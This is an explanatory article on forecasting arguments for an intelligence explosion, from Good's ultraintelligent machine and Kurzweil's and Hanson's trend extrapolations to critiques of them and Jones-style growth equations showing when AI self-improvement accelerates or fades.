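# Forecasting arguments for an intelligence explosion and critiques of them

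## What an intelligence explosion is and what forecasts of one assume

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster because AI is used to improve AI. AI systems do part of the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then speed up the next round of research. Some authors use the term more strictly, for a process in which capabilities would rise without limit before some finite date. The statistician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in the late 1950s, computer scientists and science-fiction writers took it up over the following decades, and economists have more recently written down equations for it. The idea has become practically relevant because AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

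### Good's argument and its gaps

The best-known version of the argument is a single paragraph by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
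4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine is the last invention humans will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The first three steps follow more or less from the definition. The fourth is the problem, because an explosion requires a long series of improvements, not just one better machine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit. Chalmers makes it explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans built the first such machine, and it designs machines better than humans do, it can design one better than the best that humans could build, and therefore better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

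Even if every machine can design a more intelligent one, the gains may shrink too quickly to produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. However long the series continues, no machine in it is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. The argument therefore needs a premise about the size of the gains. Chalmers calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He thinks denying this thesis is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument.

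Good's paragraph has other gaps. It gives no timescale, so it fits a process lasting a week or several centuries. Good treats intelligence as a quantity comparable across very different systems. He also infers what would happen from what a machine could do, so Chalmers adds the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention.

Good's other writings are not all as certain as the word "unquestionably". In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, Good expected an "explosion" to follow "clearly" once a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, was put to work designing a better one. But in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it only "odds on" that it does not. In a note to the same essay, Good explained that "explosive"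 meant far faster than any science had ever developed before, which is a dramatic claim but much weaker than growth without limit.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He called this the Singularity, a point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. (Ray Kurzweil uses the same word, but his forecasts extrapolate a long historical trend in technology.) Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen if hardware progress leveled off because engineers could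 not automate increasingly complex design work.

In the 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a process good at developing other processes should either stop improving or improve at a runaway pace when applied to itself, and that progress at a human pace was very unlikely. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the argument quantitative by asking how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

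The illustration is a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. With *k* below 1, the reaction dies out. The corresponding "intelligence fizzle" would occur if, for example, returns grew only with the logarithm of the work. A million units of work might then return about 20 units, and adding those 20 to the next round would raise the return by less than a ten-thousandth of a unit. With *k* slightly above 1, AI would contribute to steady compound growth like that of the world economy today. With *k* well above 1, there would be an explosion. Yudkowsky argues for this last case on the grounds that humans could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could.

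### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "AI helps AI research", "AI research is fully automated" and "AI progress accelerates by itself" as one claim. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give definitions that keep them apart. (Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.)

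When AI helps AI research, it creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Such a loop does not necessarily make progress keep accelerating. If a coding assistant makes every researcher 20 per cent faster and never improves, research speeds up once and then continues at the new pace.

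Cunningham and colleagues define full automation in terms of *automatability*, meaning that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ humans because of regulation or slow adoption. Automation also does not guarantee acceleration. If AI takes over a laboratory and works ten times as fast as the old staff, but a year later each new discovery takes ten times as much work, the laboratory is back at its former pace.

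*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. A company that triples its staff and chips every year may well make faster progress each year, but this acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue after the staff and chips stopped growing. It may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until the parts it cannot improve limit further progress.

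They use "intelligence explosion" only for the strict case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Good infers an explosion directly from something like automatability. They reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else obstructs the feedback loop.

People have used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for nearly all of these. What the uses share is that AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In this sense, the phrase does not specify the outcome, and Ord explicitly includes cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

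### Elasticity, algorithmic efficiency and compute

Economists describe the strength of each link in the loop with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input while other inputs stay fixed. In symbols, the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X* is ∂log *Y* / ∂log *X*, which equals *a* when *Y* = *X*ᵃ. If 1 per cent more researchers produce 0.5 per cent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the researchers yields about 41 per cent more improvements, since 2^0.5 is roughly 1.41. The improvements would double if the elasticity were 1 and quadruple if it were 2. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If 1 per cent better algorithms raise capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability speeds research by 0.3 per cent, then 1 per cent better algorithms speed research by 0.6 per cent.

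*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If a better method trains an equally good model with 25 chips instead of 100, efficiency has quadrupled. A simple measure is the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. They note that a fuller account would also consider how models perform on practical tasks and whether the gains depend on the scale of training.

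AI companies use computing power, or *compute*, in three ways. *Training compute* goes into the run that produces a released model. *Experimental compute* goes into testing research ideas, including unreleased trial models. *Inference compute* runs finished models, whether for customers or as automated researchers inside the company. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments.

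Software that lets a laboratory run more AI researchers doesn't necessarily let it run more experiments, so it helps to count the chips for each use separately. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips for research, with 800 for experiments and 200 for running AI researchers. Each AI researcher needs 10 chips, so the laboratory can run 20. If new software halves the chips each one needs, the laboratory can run 40 without buying more chips. But if each experiment needs as many chips as before, the 800 experimental chips support no more experiments for the 40 researchers than they did for the 20.

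### Steady doubling and shrinking doubling times

An intelligence explosion involves growth whose doubling time shrinks, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Something that grows exponentially and doubles every two years is 32 times its starting size after ten years and 1,024 times after twenty, but each doubling still takes two years.

Chalmers quotes an early example from Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work and AI systems running on those computers do the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, never exceeds four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Mathematicians call the point at which speed would become infinite a singularity,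 or a vertical asymptote.

Doubling times can also shrink without producing any such date. If successive doublings take 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 years and so on, growth is faster than any exponential, but the total time the doublings take has no upper limit. Ord argues that modellers have neglected this intermediate class because the equation they usually choose goes straight from exponential growth to growth with an asymptote.

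| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Years, if every doubling takes 2 years | Years, if the *n*th doubling takes 2/*n* years | Years, if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.86 | 3.996 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 | 7.20 | 3.999996 |

The two accelerating schedules are identical for the first two doublings and differ by only about eight months after five, so they would be hard to tell apart using early data.

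Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. He reads the asymptote as a sign that some force missing from the model must take over before that date. The model could still be a good guide for a while. If capabilities followed the right-hand column and levelled off at a millionfold gain, the model would have been accurate for twenty doublings, all within four years.

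### The chain of assumptions

Someone who forecasts an intelligence explosion that transforms society is committed to six assumptions, whether or not the forecast states them.

1. AI can do the research. This covers more than writing code. Researchers also choose which questions to pursue and judge which results to trust, an ability that people in the field call "taste". If AI can do only some of these tasks, humans go on setting the pace of the rest.

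2. Better AI speeds research up. An AI could be good enough to do all the research while its successor, with higher scores on every test, did it barely any faster. What counts here is how much extra research each gain in capability buys.

3. Discoveries do not become harder faster than AI improves. Suppose each generation of AI works twice as fast as the one before. If the next set of discoveries takes three times as much work, it will take one and a half times as long. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it will arrive in three quarters of the time.

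4. No other input holds progress back. Compute, data and human labour are the usual candidates for a *bottleneck*, an input or task that limits the whole process however much the others improve. If a project spends half its time on programming and half on waiting for test runs, instantaneous programming makes it only twice as fast. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examine whether better software alone could sustain the loop with a constant amount of hardware. If it could, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

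5. Each cycle is short. Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time, and shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote is impossible unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If building a new model always takes three months, there are four generations a year at most, however large the step between them. The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an example, shows how much timing can matter. Its *k* was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

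6. The gains reach the economy and society. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve AI, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop runs on the narrow kind. Progress could therefore race ahead in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as optimising code and parts of mathematics, while messier work changed slowly. Even broadly capable systems would have to get past regulators, local opposition to data centres and the ordinary slowness of institutions.

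## Forecasts drawn from the history of accelerating technology

Some well-known forecasts avoid most of these assumptions. They extend past trends in computers, technology or economic output, without modelling who does the research or how hard the next discovery will be.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technological progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to make the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In his account, any method eventually reaches its limits and a new one takes over.

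The strongest evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Engineers moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and progress continued through every change. Kurzweil therefore expected computing to keep improving after Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, ended.

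Kurzweil also makes a much broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the first decade counts at twice that rate, the second at four times, and so on, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. (If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000.) Unlike a computer's speed, overall progress has no agreed unit of measurement. As evidence for its rate, he relies on lists of major events and the gaps between them, and critics have concentrated on those lists.

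*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two best-known dates. He expects AI to match every human ability by 2029, and people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with AI. He calls the second event the Singularity. It involves growth too fast for unaided humans to follow, but no infinite quantity. Kurzweil published both dates in 2005 and repeated them in 2024.

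### Moravec's comparison of computers and brains

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) to do the retina's job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

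Moravec compared his estimate of the brain's computing power with the power of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The comparison is weak support for the estimate because he had no independent evidence for that fraction.

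Even a large error in the brain estimate would not change the date much. If a brain needs ten times the estimated computing power, hardware that doubles in power every 18 months would reach that level five years later. The doubling time matters more. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so they needed nearly 18 more doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. That would take until about 2016 if power doubled every year, but until about 2033 if it doubled every two years.

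Moravec's dates changed partly because he began making forecasts for cheaper machines. In the 1988 book *Mind Children* he expected a supercomputer as powerful as a brain by 2010, and a personal computer that powerful around 2028. In 1998 he predicted that the necessary hardware would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s and that human-level AI would arrive by 2040. He argued that AI research had to wait for cheap machines because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person.

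### Hanson's growth eras

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, extrapolates from the growth of the whole economy. His *IEEE Spectrum* article "Economics of the Singularity" (2008) divides human history into three eras of roughly steady exponential growth.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
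| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson then supposes that the next jump will resemble the last two. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives a doubling time of three months, and dividing by 250 gives about three weeks. Hanson's own range is shorter, a week to a month, which fits the industrial doubling time of about six years from his earlier work. If each era lasts a similar number of doublings, the next era is already overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, the next era begins around 2075.

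He thinks the most likely cause is a machine that can replace human labour, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines as capable as humans would be enough, even if they never improved themselves. He is therefore forecasting explosive economic growth, which could happen without an intelligence explosion.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted the eras to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, but he had just two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. The forecast depends on jumps between eras, and the human economy has made only two. Hanson gets a third by comparing the growth of animal brains with the growth of human populations, which are different quantities.

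With so few jumps, the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson's preferred model gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Another model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7, and gives a range of two and a half weeks to four years. When Hanson used only data up to 1900, this second model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold. The actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred model also implies that world output would be doubling every 12 or 13 years around 2020, but it took about 19 years to double before 2019. In a later version of the paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fairly wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

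Other researchers fit the same history with one continuously accelerating curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates that the growth rate of world output rises with output to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. If the curve is extended, output becomes infinite, with 2047 as the median estimate of the year. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but thinks it may indicate that output will increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could collapse.

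An earlier forecast based on this type of curve failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive and population growing at less than half its rate in the late 1960s.

### Objections to the curves

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken S-curves for exponentials. An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Modis (2012) shows in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the exponential does not rise 15 per cent above the S-curve until the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. For example, an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, although by 1951 production had reached about a fifth of its eventual ceiling.

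Modis is right that an exponential trend cannot rule out a ceiling. But until growth falls below the exponential trend, the data also cannot show whether the ceiling is ten times or a million times the current level. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that new ones keep replacing old ones. Modis answers that a series of S-curves adds up to one larger S-curve, which must level off too. This may be true, but it does not establish when growth will level off.

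Two other critics attacked Kurzweil's best-known chart, which runs from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each major event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that a chart drawn this way will seem to show a singularity happening "now", whatever year it is drawn. If a historian lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago, the gaps are 9,000, 900, 90 and 9 years, which make a perfectly straight line. A historian in 1500 who spaced events the same way would get the same line, ending in 1500.

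The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied with events from 15 independent lists, which also fell along a straight line. This answers Myers well, because 15 compilers are unlikely to have chosen events to suit Kurzweil. But it doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because all 15 could remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

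The physicist Jonathan Huebner looked for acceleration in patents but found that patents per thousand technical workers peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. This measure is crude because a patent count depends on patent law and gives trivial and great inventions equal weight. Total progress can also speed up while each worker produces less, if the number of workers grows fast enough, and AI could increase the number of "workers" enormously.

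Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen predicted a "complexity brake," meaning that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. AI developers have since avoided much of this problem, making their systems far more capable by training larger neural networks on more data without first working out how human intelligence works. Their discoveries might still become harder to make, but only evidence about AI research can show whether they will.

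The economist Robert Gordon points out that measured economic growth slowed around 1970 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. If overall progress doubled every decade, growth should probably have risen. Instead, US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent once it reaches 200.

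This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's claim of general acceleration, but much weaker evidence against Hanson, who expects long periods of steady growth before each jump. That expectation is also a weakness in his theory, because steady growth can hardly ever count against it.

### How the dated predictions have turned out

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | Wrong |
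| Moravec, 1998 | Supercomputers as powerful as a brain within about a decade | Correct for his figure of 100 million MIPS, which supercomputers passed in 2005 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Moore's law ends by 2019 | Transistor counts still rising, but more slowly |
| Modis, 2012 | Transistors per chip rise less than eightfold, then level off | Wrong: from about 3 billion to 80 billion by 2022 |
| Modis, 2012 | Internet use outside the US and EU levels off at 33 per cent | Wrong: about two thirds of all people online by 2022 |
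| Modis, 2012 | US economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | No steady slowdown: mostly 2 to 3 per cent a year |

Moravec's prediction about cheap hardware has also proved fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 (about $900 in 1998 money), does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, compared with Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second for the brain. Operations and instructions are not quite equivalent, and the card has only about a four-thousandth of the memory that Moravec thought a brain needed. On this rough comparison, computing power doubled about every 17 months, more slowly than the yearly doubling that he and Kurzweil reported around 2000.

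Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 have not arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". Kurzweil uses the word for a billionfold increase in human intelligence, which has not happened, so Altman must mean something weaker.

*Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), which began as a talk in 2021, tests the exponential trend more directly. It fits an exponential and an S-curve to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, that Kurzweil had also used. The two curves fit about equally well, except at the most recent point. The exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and the S-curve predicted the next one in 2033. Modis saw no event since the 1990s comparable to the Internet or nuclear energy, and concluded that the S-curve was right.

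Modis has since changed his mind about the milestones, and in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as one comparable to the Internet. By that standard, both curves failed. The exponential predicted five milestones too early, and the S-curve was ten years late. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he now forecasts that AI's impact will exceed the Internet's and that change will slow after a further milestone around 2050. His dates do not yet show a slowdown, since the gaps between his last five milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years.

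### What a trend can show about a feedback loop

Economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice in history, which is a reason not to assume that it will stay at its present rate. The trend in a measurable quantity, such as computing speed, can also be a good guide to that quantity for decades, but it is a much weaker guide to what people will do with faster computers.

A trend also doesn't show what causes it. Suppose two laboratories' AI systems both double in capability every year. One laboratory achieves this by repeatedly doubling its staff, the other by having its AI do more and more of the research. Their charts would look identical, but only the second laboratory has self-sustaining acceleration. Kurzweil's computing chart can't distinguish these cases, because by his own account some of the progress came from people putting more resources into computers.

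A growth curve can fit past data without showing when the feedback loop behind it will end. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, better technology fed more people, and population growth sped up. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and better technology no longer led to more people. Von Foerster's curve had fitted about 2,000 years of population data but gave no sign of this change. To predict whether an AI feedback loop will keep going, a forecaster has to estimate how much research better AI can do and how much more research the next improvement will take.

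## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Economists combine those two quantities in an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how an economy accumulates technology. Several recent models of AI progress start from this equation.

### The growth equation

In Jones's equation, the rate of improvement depends on the number of researchers and on how far technology has already advanced:

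d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- *L* is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, since 2^0.6 is roughly 1.52.
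- β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become as *A* rises, which economists call "fishing out". With β = 0.5, the same researchers add 1.41 times as much to *A* each year once *A* has doubled. But *A* is now twice as large, so its percentage growth has fallen by 29 per cent.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

If the number of researchers stays constant, growth keeps slowing. With β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. In Jones's account, real economies kept growing steadily because a rising population supplied more researchers.

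AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's 2026 paper, sets out how recent models include this. Suppose AI does all the research and a laboratory runs its AI workers on a fixed amount of compute, *C*. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many workers, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

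d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1−β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

Only *A* changes on the right-hand side, so everything depends on whether λ is larger than β:

- If λ is less than β, the growth rate falls as *A* rises and progress fades.
- If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant and *A* grows exponentially.
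- If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with *A*. Progress accelerates, and in the equation *A* becomes infinite at a finite date.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a laboratory needs 1.78 times as many researchers after each doubling of *A* to keep the growth rate steady. The doubling gives it twice as many, so growth speeds up. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, it needs 2.38 times as many but gets only twice as many, so growth slows down.

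Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the same three regimes with this ratio, which they write as *r*. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it equals 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. The two examples have *r* = 1.2 and *r* = 0.8. Researchers have only rough estimates of the real value.

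The amount of compute affects how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates or fades. With λ = 0.6, doubling *C* makes growth 1.52 times as fast. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) also finds, using a more general model, that the amount of compute doesn't determine whether progress accelerates or fades. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

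The step *L* = *C* × *A* is a large simplification. It treats savings in training a model as savings in running it, and it leaves out the chips that experiments need. It also lets the number of AI workers grow, but not their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be something of a lower bound, because AI could also research how to make itself smarter. That is reasonable if AI can do all of the research and nothing else runs short, but both conditions are assumptions built into the equation.

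### Two worked cases

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, with every doubling of *A*. Each doubling therefore takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes 4 months, the second takes 3.7 and the third 3.5. In the mathematical limit, infinitely many doublings would take 4 / (1 − 0.933) months, or about five years.

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. The first three take 4, 4.3 and 4.6 months, and *A* never becomes infinite.

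| Doublings of *A* | Total gain | Time with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Time with λ = β | Time with λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 17.5 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 3.7 years | 6.7 years | 13.9 years |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 4.4 years | 10 years | 32.5 years |

Progress that fades can still be very fast. Even with λ = 0.4, efficiency rises a thousandfold in under five years, because the first doubling takes only four months and the slowdown is gradual. Society would still find it hard to adapt to change this fast, even without an explosion.

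The date of the limit is also very sensitive to λ. The limit is five years away if λ is 0.6, nearly ten if λ is 0.55, and about two and a half if λ is 0.7. A forecaster who can't measure λ to within 0.1 can't give a useful date, and may not know which regime applies.

### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues give a rule that works for more complicated models. They multiply the elasticities along each loop that leads from *A* back to its rate of improvement, then add the products. If the total is greater than 1, the model produces self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold is 1 because percentage growth rises only if a 1 per cent increase in *A* raises d*A*/d*t* by more than 1 per cent.

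Jones's equation with AI workers has two loops. One runs directly from existing technology to new discoveries, and its strength is 1 − β, or 0.5. The other runs through the AI workforce. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency gives 1 per cent more workers, who make 0.6 per cent more discoveries, so this loop's strength is 1 × λ, or 0.6. The total is 1.1, and progress accelerates because this is above 1. If λ were 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and progress would fade.

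The same rule applies when AI workers become better instead of more numerous. If 1 per cent better algorithms speed up research by 0.6 per cent through higher capability, adding the 0.5 from the direct loop again gives a total of 1.1. A forecaster can apply the rule by measuring how much each link responds, without a theory of intelligence. But if any link's response is close to zero, the whole loop has almost no effect, however strong its other links are.

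Several weak feedback loops can together pass a threshold that none would pass alone. For example, AI companies can spend their revenue on chips and data, which adds loops through the economy. When several stocks grow at once, the strengths of the loops can't simply be added. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition, which still requires the combined loops to overcome diminishing returns.

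Burtsev applies similar reasoning to competing laboratories. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, as the strength of AI's contribution to further research divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In Jones's equation with AI workers, this is λ/β. Suppose an improvement in one laboratory leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at a rival that copies or builds on it, and that the rival's improvements spread in the same way. Each laboratory's progress would fade in isolation, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. An estimate based on one company's internal data could therefore miss a feedback loop across the industry.

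### Why acceleration can stop

The elasticities will probably change over time. If they never did, a total above 1 today would mean acceleration forever. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways such changes could end a growth spurt.

The first involves AI that can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If that step becomes 10 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If it becomes 100 times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5 units and overall efficiency rises 1.98-fold. The other step is now a bottleneck, so the self-improvement loop that looked strong at the start has almost no effect by the end.

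The second is limited room for improvement. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50 per cent of its maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result with little computing power, as when making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of models, where testing an idea properly takes a lot of computing power. If they are right, early measurements will tend to overstate how long the acceleration can last, because they will mostly cover the easy improvements.

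Burtsev models the ceiling by making research harder as capability nears the limit of the current approach to AI. In one simulation, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and drops below it again well before AI reaches a level he labels artificial general intelligence. Even so, the brief acceleration brings AI to that level after 13 years instead of 24. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not a forecast. He also notes that a new scientific approach could raise the ceiling and set off another period of acceleration.

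Links can strengthen as AI learns to do more of the research, so a total below 1 today doesn't rule out later acceleration. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every later level of capability. He treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how the elasticity has been changing.

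### Infinity requires ever-shorter cycles

Jones's equation is continuous, so each improvement immediately helps produce the next. Real AI research works in cycles. Researchers have an idea, test it, train a model that uses it, and only then put the better model to work.

The accelerating case looks quite different if the AI workforce improves only in fixed four-month cycles, each ending when a new model is ready. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 as before, the first cycle again doubles efficiency. After 15 cycles, or five years, efficiency has risen about 10 million-fold, and each cycle multiplies it by more than five. Steady doubling would have given a 33,000-fold gain. But efficiency is still finite, whereas the continuous equation has already reached infinity by then.

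Efficiency is also finite on every later date, because only finitely many cycles will have finished by then. For a singularity, Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

1. The cycles shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from all those cycles add up to infinity.

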